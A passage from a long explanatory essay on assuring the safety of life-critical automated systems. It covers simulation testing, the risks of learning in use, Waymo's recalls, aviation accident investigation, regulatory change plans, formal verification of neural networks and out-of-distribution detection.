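Even in a simulator, most miles are uneventful. Testers can save time with importance sampling, which means making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting the results for the change. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and that the car hits one in a thousand of them. Ordinary driving would produce one such collision per billion miles. If the simulator stages the event every 100 miles, a collision occurs about every 100,000 miles. Because the event is now 10,000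 times as common, the testers count each collision as a ten-thousandth of one. They arrive at the same rate with a ten-thousandth of the driving. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues extended the technique by using machine learning to train the simulated traffic around a car to make dangerous moves when they were most informative.

The correction is only as accurate as the real-world frequency it uses. If it assumes that pedestrians step out once in a million miles but they actually do so five times, the estimate is too low by a factor of five, and more simulation will not reveal the error. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically rely on validated simulation models, or on detailed data that developers may not have.

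Testing against a list of scenarios has a further weakness, which shows up when the overall failure rate is written as a sum:

failure rate = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + failures in scenarios that are not on the list

Here f is how often a scenario occurs per mile and q is the probability that the car fails in it. Simulation can measure each q very precisely, but it provides no information about the last term. For example, Uber's car could have passed every test on a list of scenarios that left out pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

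Real driving can put a limit on the last term. If a fleet drives n miles without meeting a scenario that is missing from the list, the 3/n rule implies that such scenarios probably occur no more than 3/n times per mile. Most of them will not kill anyone. If one in a thousand does, 275,000 miles without a new scenario, rather than 275 million, are enough to show that their contribution to the death rate is probably below the rate for human drivers. But testers have to recognise a new scenario when they meet one, and one in a thousand is a guess about situations that nobody has yet described.

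## Why not let the system learn from its mistakes?

The objection to letting a life-critical system learn from its mistakes is that somebody may have to be hurt before it has anything to learn from. The idea seems natural because people learn this way, and because testers can't list every dangerous situation in advance, so a system will meet some of them for the first time in use.

This objection is strongest against online learning, where changes take effect immediately, and weaker against offline retraining, where developers check them first. It makes little sense against organisations learning from accidents, because a hospital or airline that ignored an accident would make another more likely.

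### Changing while in use

Safety engineers approve a system on evidence of how that system behaves. In his blog post *Autonomous Systems and Safety*, Winfield points out that this assumes the system will never change, so the approval is no longer valid if the system keeps learning. A reader replied that developers can freeze the network for each release and use data from the field to train the next one. Winfield agreed that this solves the problem of learning, but not that of explaining what a network has learned.

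A system that learns in use can also draw the wrong lesson from a case because its own actions changed the outcome. Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off for 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond quickly and prevent it in 40 of them. The records then show 20 cases of sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, so an alarm that learned from them would become less sensitive to the kind of patients it had helped. Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh warned of this effect in a 2019 article, arguing that predictive models in medicine could be victims of their own success. Offline retraining on the same records has the same problem, but it gives developers a chance to notice it before release.

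Serious errors are also too rare for the system to learn much from them. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet driving that much would have one death about every 46 weeks. If ten faults caused these deaths equally often, each would cause one about every nine years.

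### What a system must know to learn safely

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours actions that score well. A system that starts with no knowledge can learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it. Researchers in safe exploration study how much of the resulting damage can be avoided.

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Agustin Castellano, Hancheng Min and colleagues studied a simple version of the problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses from a set of actions without knowing which are unsafe. They proved that the system can discard all the unsafe actions after a limited number of harmful trials on average, if it is allowed to sometimes discard a safe one too.

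Their method builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the evidence after every trial. Suppose an acceptable action causes harm 1 per cent of the time and an unacceptable one 10 per cent. Each harm multiplies the likelihood ratio of "unacceptable" to "acceptable" by 10, and each harmless trial multiplies it by 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. If the ratio starts at 1 and the system discards an action when it reaches 20, two harms in the first 18 trials are enough. With a limit of 10, one harm on the first trial is enough, but the system will discard more acceptable actions.

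Even the stricter limit requires one harm, which may be tolerable if a robot is scratched but not if a patient dies.

Avoiding harm altogether requires knowledge from outside the learning process. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues described a method called SafeOpt, which needs at least one action already known to be safe and a limit on how quickly the results can change between similar actions. Ignoring measurement noise, the largest safe step is

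safe step = safety margin ÷ fastest possible change

Suppose an insulin pump treats a patient whose blood glucose settles at 6 mmol/L on the current dose and must not fall below 4. If an extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 0.5, the pump can safely try up to (6 − 4) ÷ 0.5 = 4 extra units. But if this patient is twice as sensitive as the designers assumed, those four units will bring glucose down to 2, which is dangerously low. The four-unit limit is guaranteed to be safe only if the 0.5 maximum holds for this patient. The pump can't safely discover that maximum by experimenting with large doses, so doctors have to supply it from what they know about other patients.

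The system must also be able to recover from an action that turns out badly. An insulin pump that delivers too much today can deliver less tomorrow, but a car that enters a bend too fast may have no safe action left.

### Repairing one bug at a time

Developers can avoid experimenting on the public by testing the system, repairing the errors they find and testing again. This improves a poor program quickly. Butler and Finelli examined results from an earlier experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan had removed bugs from six programs. One program, A1, still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one bug was removed, but on 0.08 per cent after six were removed.

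The NASA researchers then asked how long this process would take to reach their aviation target of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per decision. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of A1's failure probability:

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415n

Here n is the position of a bug in the order of removal, and p is the probability that an input triggers it. Each p is about a quarter of the one before, so each bug takes about four times as long to find as the previous one. At ten tests a second, the formula gives these waiting times:

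| Bug | Probability per input | Average wait to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 minutes |
| 10th | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 31 hours |
| 15th | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 years |
| 20th | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4,900 years |
| 23rd | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 340,000 years |

The program meets the target only after the 23rd repair. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be fixed to meet the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a system that makes one decision a minute and is tested at a thousand times its normal speed, finding that bug would take 19 to 66 years.

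A straight line fitted to six points only weakly supports a prediction this far beyond the data, and the prediction may well be too optimistic. A1's last three repairs each reduced its failure probability by about a third on average, not three-quarters. At that slower rate, the program would need about 65 more repairs after the sixth. The formula also assumes that repairs never introduce new bugs.

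However, the waiting times assume that engineers find bugs only by running the program until it fails. Someone who reads the code can find a bug that would almost never show up in a test, and an investigator who understands one failure can remove a whole class of similar ones. The calculation is therefore an argument against relying on trial and error to reach an extremely low failure rate. Repairs can still help, and a system with a looser target may need only the early ones, which take little testing time.

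### Waymo and the school buses

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account to the US vehicle safety regulator, the new predictions could cause this feature to wrongly treat a car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus. The car could then drive on before the lights were off.

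Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

This is a fairly good example of correcting a fault before it injures anyone. Waymo found the problem from a near miss, and an update reached the whole fleet eight weeks after the first known case. But the problem had itself come from a software change, and children in the road were exposed to it during those weeks. NPR reports that schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

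The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off times. Topka, who directs defect investigations at the regulator, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Two months after the update, Waymo's cars were still on the road at those times. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, one of them stopped in Austin for a bus that was loading students. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past.

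The November update could not have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. Human drivers did no better that morning. The Waymo car was the first to stop, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the reported incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The update didn't end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty software had been in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the inquiry opened almost a year after that. If, for example, 40 incidents occurred in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 50, the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. A proper comparison would also account for school holidays, fleet size and how closely people were watching.

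Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if somebody reports the violation and the police act on it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

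Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and changed the software. The change was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give the zones more weight against other hazards and slow down if they might be inside one. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong based on Waymo's filing. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state.

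The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had recurred after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem effectively. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in other states too. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, this time covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company was still developing the remedy.

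It filed a second recall the same day, over a collision in May. A car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Other vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle. The software had dropped the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Knowledge of that crash evidently didn't prevent a related fault in another company's cars eight years later.

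In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo called the two recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. That description has some merit, since the overall crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), and a company that never filed a recall might just be looking less carefully for problems. But the June correction didn't work well enough, and Waymo discovered this from cars on public freeways. Nobody was hurt, partly because no worker happened to be in the cars' path.

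This kind of learning is much easier to defend when the operator stops the dangerous activity until it understands the fault. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May, but resumed before it had a lasting fix.

### How aviation learned from accidents

Commercial flying became extremely safe largely because people studied its accidents. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows both the value of studying accidents and the danger of doing it badly. In January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers didn't know why, so they made dozens of modifications to address possible causes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up, killing 21 people.

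Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. This discovery helped engineers design safer aircraft, including ones that had little in common with the Comet.

Investigators could learn so much from one accident because they looked for a mechanism, not a failure rate. Once engineers knew how the cracks had formed, they could look for the same weakness in any pressurised cabin. They could have predicted very little about the next aircraft from the fact alone that two Comets had crashed. The rarity of serious errors is therefore a bigger obstacle for a learning algorithm, which needs many examples, than for a team of investigators.

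Investigators can also learn from events in which nobody is hurt. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, US authorities set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, so that pilots could report such events without fear of punishment and other airlines could hear about them.

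Developers can also study fatal situations without creating new ones, by simulating crashes that have already happened. In 2021, Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in the place of one of the drivers. They reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is limited evidence of safety, because the company was simulating its own product.

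Even in aviation, people can die between the discovery of a fault and its correction. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a false reading and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated internally that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA had recognized the danger but still had not grounded the aircraft when the second crash happened three months later.

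### The cost of waiting

Refusing to release an imperfect system can also kill people. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare putting automated cars on sale when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran the model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them.

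In the short term, early release saved more lives under nearly all the assumptions, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more under all of them, in many cases over half a million more.

The main reason is simple. Ignoring differences between roads and drivers, the number of lives saved in a year is

deaths with human drivers × share of driving that is automated × reduction in risk

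Suppose human drivers kill 37,000 people a year. If automated cars do a tenth of the driving and are 30 per cent safer, they save 37,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1,110 lives a year. A country that waits doesn't save those lives, and when it allows the cars, it still has to replace its old ones. Automated cars already on the road can also improve through updates, so early buyers don't have to keep the first, mediocre version.

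The model depends on several assumptions that could fail. The cars must be safer than human drivers when they go on sale, but by the method in RAND's earlier study, confirming a 10 per cent lower death rate by driving alone would take about 50 billion miles. They must keep improving after release, but Waymo's August 2025 update made its cars worse at handling school buses. Early deaths must also not turn the public against the technology. If a scandal delayed adoption by five years when the cars would have been saving 10,000 lives a year, 50,000 more people would die, far more than a small fleet would have saved in a few years of early release.

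The calculation also counts total deaths without considering who agreed to the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in an automated car, but a pedestrian or road worker hasn't agreed to share the road with one. Volunteers in a medical trial give informed consent, and an independent committee can stop the trial if the treatment seems to be harming them. People who live where a company is improving its cars don't have these protections.

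Defenders of early release can reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, including learners and people who are likely to drive drunk. This reply is good if the cars reduce the risk to pedestrians, but much weaker if they mostly save their own passengers and put other people at greater risk. A regulator can reduce the conflict by starting with a small fleet on easy roads, publishing separate results for people outside the cars, and agreeing in advance on what would stop the expansion.

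### How regulators allow change

US federal law generally doesn't require a carmaker to get approval before it releases new driving software. The regulator acts after a defect appears, usually through a recall. By contrast, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive.

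In 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

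For a sepsis alarm, a plan might allow yearly retraining on a hospital's own records. The protocol could require every new version to find at least as many septic patients as the old one, without more false alarms, on records the developers had kept out of training. If a new version failed, the hospital would keep the old one. Extending the alarm from adults to children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

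The guidance doesn't rule out online learning, since it covers automatic updates as well as those that developers install, and allows versions to differ between hospitals. But a manufacturer must specify in advance what may change and how it will check the result. That is much harder for a system that adjusts itself after every patient than for one that its developers retrain once a year. The protocol also catches only faults that its tests cover. A similar plan for Waymo's prediction software would have prevented the school-bus fault only if somebody had thought to test whether cars stayed still behind a bus.

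The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been stricter. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that are trained offline and frozen from the time of approval, not systems that keep learning in flight. An aircraft manufacturer can still use data from service to improve a model, but must treat the new version as a design change and show that it is safe before passengers fly with it.

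## Can correct behaviour be proved mathematically?

Somebody has to show that a retrained model is safe before passengers fly with it. Testing covers only the inputs that testers try, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one. Jackson explains in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that this matters because software is not continuous, so a program that handles one input correctly may still fail on another that is almost identical.

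To prove something about a system f, an engineer needs an exact description of it, a set of inputs X and a property P that the output must have. The claim then has the form

for every x in X, f(x) has property P

For the three-line sepsis alarm, X could be all patients with a systolic pressure of 90 or less, and P could be that the alarm goes off. The proof is trivial, because one of the rules raises the alarm for exactly these patients. The proof doesn't cover patients outside X or show that 90 is the right threshold.

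### Gaps and conflicts in rules

Suppose a hospital extends the alarm so that it chooses between actions:

- If the pulse is over 130 or the temperature is under 36 °C, call a doctor.
- If the pulse is 91 to 130 and staff suspect an infection, repeat the readings in an hour.
- If the pulse is 90 or less, do nothing.

A checking program finds gaps by searching for readings that meet none of the conditions, and conflicts by searching for readings that meet more than one. All pulses between two thresholds have the same effect, so the program doesn't have to try every reading. Here the pulse has four bands (90 or less, between 90 and 91, 91 to 130, and over 130), the temperature has two, and staff either suspect an infection or don't, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations to check.

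Ten of them match exactly one rule. Three match two rules. For example, a patient with a pulse of 80 and a temperature of 35 °C gets both "call a doctor" and "do nothing". Three match no rule, including a patient with a pulse of 100, a normal temperature and no suspected infection, and any patient with a normal temperature and a pulse of 90.5. A monitor that averages its readings could easily report 90.5, and a person reading the rules would probably overlook the gap between 90 and 91.

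### Systems with memory

Many systems also store information about earlier events, and their next action depends on this stored state. Engineers can verify such a system by model checking. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If a property holds in every state it reaches, it holds however long the system runs.

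Suppose two trains share a section of single track. Each train is either away, holding permission to enter, or inside the section. If the signalling gives a train permission whenever nobody is inside, a model checker finds a collision in four steps. Train A gets permission, train B gets permission because the section is still empty, and then both enter. Testers could miss this because it happens only when both trains ask within the same short interval. If the signalling instead gives permission only when the other train is away, the checker finds that the trains can reach only five of the nine combinations, and none of the five has both trains inside.

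A signalling system that never let any train in would pass the same check, so engineers also have to state what the system must eventually do, for example give every waiting train permission to enter.

The number of combinations grows quickly, from 9 with two trains to about 3.5 billion with twenty. Checkers can often handle large groups of states together, but a complete aircraft or hospital system is usually too big, so engineers check a simplified model of it. The proof then doesn't cover anything the simplification left out.

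### Bounds on a neural network

A neural network is also a mathematical function, so engineers can try to prove properties of it. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its output is

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Each max term is a unit of the network that passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

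Interval bounds give a quick first estimate of the range of y. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the other unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. y could reach 2 only if x₁ were larger than x₂ by 1 and x₂ were also larger than x₁ by 1, which is impossible.

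Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim that it never exceeds 1.5. A claim that y never exceeds 0.9 would be false, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

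*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains why this gets harder in larger networks. Apart from units like these, a network only multiplies and adds, which standard methods handle easily. But each of these units has two cases, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

Verification programs avoid most of these cases. For a small set of inputs, the bounds often show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, so the unit needs no split. The programs can also drop a whole group of cases once the group's bound is tight enough.

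Another option is to split the input ranges. In the example, halving each range gives four squares, and interval bounds prove a maximum of 1 on each. This works well with a few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel value in a photograph would create far too many pieces to check.

### Collision avoidance in the air

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early design used a very large table of advice, which engineers proposed compressing into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The networks are well suited to proof because their inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write down what each network should do. For example, it must not report that there is no conflict when another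 aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Guy Katz and colleagues tested their verification program on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). The program could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), which used the program, Reluplex solves the linear part of the problem first and deals with the units' two cases only when it has to, so it can often ignore many of them. Some of the original proofs still took days, and others never finished.

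The same networks are now an easy test for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

But these properties concern one piece of advice at a time, and avoiding a collision takes a sequence. A network that alternated between "turn left" and "turn right" could give acceptable advice at every moment while the aircraft flew almost straight ahead. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find where they could begin. Where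 this failed to prove safety, they made the cells smaller until they found encounters in which the original system, without the division into cells, also had a collision.

### What verification programs can do now

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of current methods. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven programs and 16 groups of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 programs and 24 groups, containing 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, which settled 94 per cent of the questions. These are some of its results:

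| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

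Size is not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The program settled every question about the largest network, though some of those questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. It left 77 of 200 questions open for vision transformers, which are much smaller but have more complicated units. The transformer set also excluded easy questions. No program proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

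Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition was trained on small colour photographs in ten categories. It classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66 per cent a program could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255 would not alter the answer. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classified only 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of these images correctly.

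The verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer partly blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none in the main track, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI programming tool.

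A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner, and received full points. The proofs may be correct, because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. But nobody has independently confirmed them, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other networks. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every program to output a proof that a separate checker can verify.

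Rounding is another source of doubt. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results, and two computers may round differently. This hardly matters if a network's true maximum output is 1 and the limit is 1.5, but it could matter if the limit is 1. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so in principle one program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both would get points. Delseny and colleagues acknowledged rounding as a concern but left it out of their work on certification.

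### Nobody can define a pedestrian

To prove that a system behaves correctly, engineers must specify the right answer for every input the proof covers. They can do this for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and speeds. For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, they would need a formula that separates all images containing a pedestrian from all those that don't. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, and if one existed, it could replace the network.

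Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take a test image a, whose correct label they know, and show that

every image x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i gets the same label as a

If each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image can change by up to 2 steps in either direction, such a proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷² images, far more than anyone could test. But if the camera moves slightly, the values at the edges of objects can change by much more than 2 steps, so the next frame of the same scene will often fall outside the proof, and an image of a pedestrian in a different coat almost certainly will. A robust network can also be inaccurate. For example, a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust, but it is wrong about every image without one.

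Some researchers prove robustness to changes that could happen in the real world. One group of problems in the 2026 competition concerned a moving camera in an indoor scene, and the winner proved 93 of 100 properties. However, the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

In other problems, a second neural network replaces the camera. It generates an image from a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, so engineers can state the correct answer in terms of those numbers. The proof covers every image the second network can generate from numbers within the chosen ranges, but a real camera may produce images that the network cannot generate.

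### Assumptions about the world

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use automatic emergency braking to show what a safety proof for a whole system could look like. Let S be a set of situations that engineers know to be safe. They want to prove that

EB(S) ⊆ S

which means that emergency braking, starting from any situation in S, always leads to another situation in S.

How useful a proof is for a real car depends on how accurately it describes the road and the sensors. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that slows by 7 m/s² stops in 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, so an engineer can prove that it will not hit a stationary obstacle 35 metres away if it brakes immediately. On a wet road where it slows by only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle, although the proof contains no mistake. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle.

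Rueß and Burton note that current safety standards call for a complete specification before a system enters service, but engineers mainly use AI for surroundings they can't fully describe in advance. Jackson recommends listing every assumption, including that the compiler works and that operators follow their instructions, so that somebody is responsible for checking each one. He also recommends stating properties in terms of the physical world. For a radiotherapy machine, the property should limit the dose the patient receives, because a proof about beam strength alone could miss other causes of an overdose. He cites the A320 accident at Warsaw as an example of this mistake, because the software relied on sensor signals as a proxy for the aircraft being on the ground.

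### Proving a narrow property

Supporters of formal proof can reply that a proof doesn't have to cover everything a network does. Jackson argues that a dependable system needs strong evidence for its critical properties and can have weaker evidence for the rest. For example, a radiotherapy machine may sometimes be out of service, but it must never give an overdose.

Engineers can often prove such a property without analysing the network. Suppose a network decides how much extra insulin a pump should deliver, and a simple piece of software limits each dose to 4 units:

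dose = min(amount requested by the network, 4)

The software can never command a dose of more than 4 units of insulin, whatever the network requests, and retraining the network doesn't change this. Engineers still have to show that the pump delivers what the software commands, that the software limits how often it can give a dose, and that 4 units is safe for the patient. The limit also doesn't prevent a patient from getting too little insulin.

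A simple, proved component can guard an unproved one in this way, but Rueß and Burton think that such designs suit only a fairly small class of systems. They work best when doing less is safe and the simple component can detect when to step in without relying on the network. A car on a public road often meets neither condition. Engineers could prove that its software never commands more than 30 km/h on streets that its map marks as near a school. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would stop in about 5 metres from 30 km/h, compared with about 14 metres from 50 km/h. But it would still have to detect a child in the road before braking.

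## Can a system recognise inputs it was not built for?

A network that finds every child in its test images may miss a child in a snowstorm if none of those images showed snow. The National Academies point out that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, depends on the system operating in environments like those its designers considered. If a system could detect that it had left those environments, it could stop or call a person before acting on a wrong answer. For learned systems, engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. An out-of-distribution input, or unusual input, is one unlike the data the system was built on.

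### Checks on readings and rules

The simplest check is whether an input falls within a valid range. A sepsis alarm that rejects any pulse above 250 will not act on a reading of 300 from a loose sensor. Software can also reject missing values and wrong formats. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the faults that lead to wrong predictions in use.

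A faulty sensor can give a wrong reading that is still within the valid range, as happened on Lion Air flight 610. Comparing two sensors can expose such a fault but can't show which sensor is wrong.

Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes how to find the broken sensor in a network of more than 500 African weather stations. Temperature and humidity usually vary together, so a program can calculate how surprising each combination is:

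surprise = −log P(temperature, humidity)

The score for a combination of temperature and humidity readings is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a one-in-ten combination scores 2.3 and a one-in-10,000 combination scores 9.2. If a combination scores high but the recent temperatures look normal by themselves, the humidity sensor is probably broken.

Developers can also write a system's operating domain into its software as a list of conditions to check. A driverless car might run only on mapped roads, in daylight and without heavy rain. One line of code can check whether a patient still lacks the blood count that Epic's second sepsis model needs. Such checks need few resources and are easy to prove correct, but they cover only the conditions that somebody listed. Checking that a road is mapped, for example, won't detect that workers closed a lane this morning.

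A rule-based system should also have separate outputs for "no rule applies" and "no danger". A stricter version would report every abnormal finding that no rule had used. This might have drawn attention to the diarrhoea of McCarthy's cholera patient, if the program had a place to record it.

### Doubt in the answer

Range checks don't work for photographs, because every pixel in a picture of a strange object has an ordinary brightness. Detectors for learned systems instead calculate a score S(x) for the whole input and raise an alarm if

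S(x) ≥ λ

where λ is a threshold that people choose. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, use this general form to compare about 40 methods, many of which differ only in how they calculate S.

The most basic method uses the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a number s for each class it knows and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p₁ = e^s₁ ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₖ)

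The detector raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities is low. This method relies on the highest probability being lower for unusual inputs. But it may also be low for a blurred photograph of a familiar animal, and it may be very high for a pattern that looks like static to a person.

The energy score uses the same numbers without converting them into probabilities:

energy = −log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₖ)

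Suppose a network with two classes gives one image the numbers 10 and 8, and another image 2 and 0. The higher probability is 88 per cent for both images, because it depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so the second image looks more unusual. The method relies on familiar images producing larger numbers, which ordinary training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

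### Distance from the training data

Before a network chooses a class, it reduces the image to a list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far these are from the features of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this for each class and keeps the smallest result:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the new image, μ is the average for the class, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how closely they vary together.

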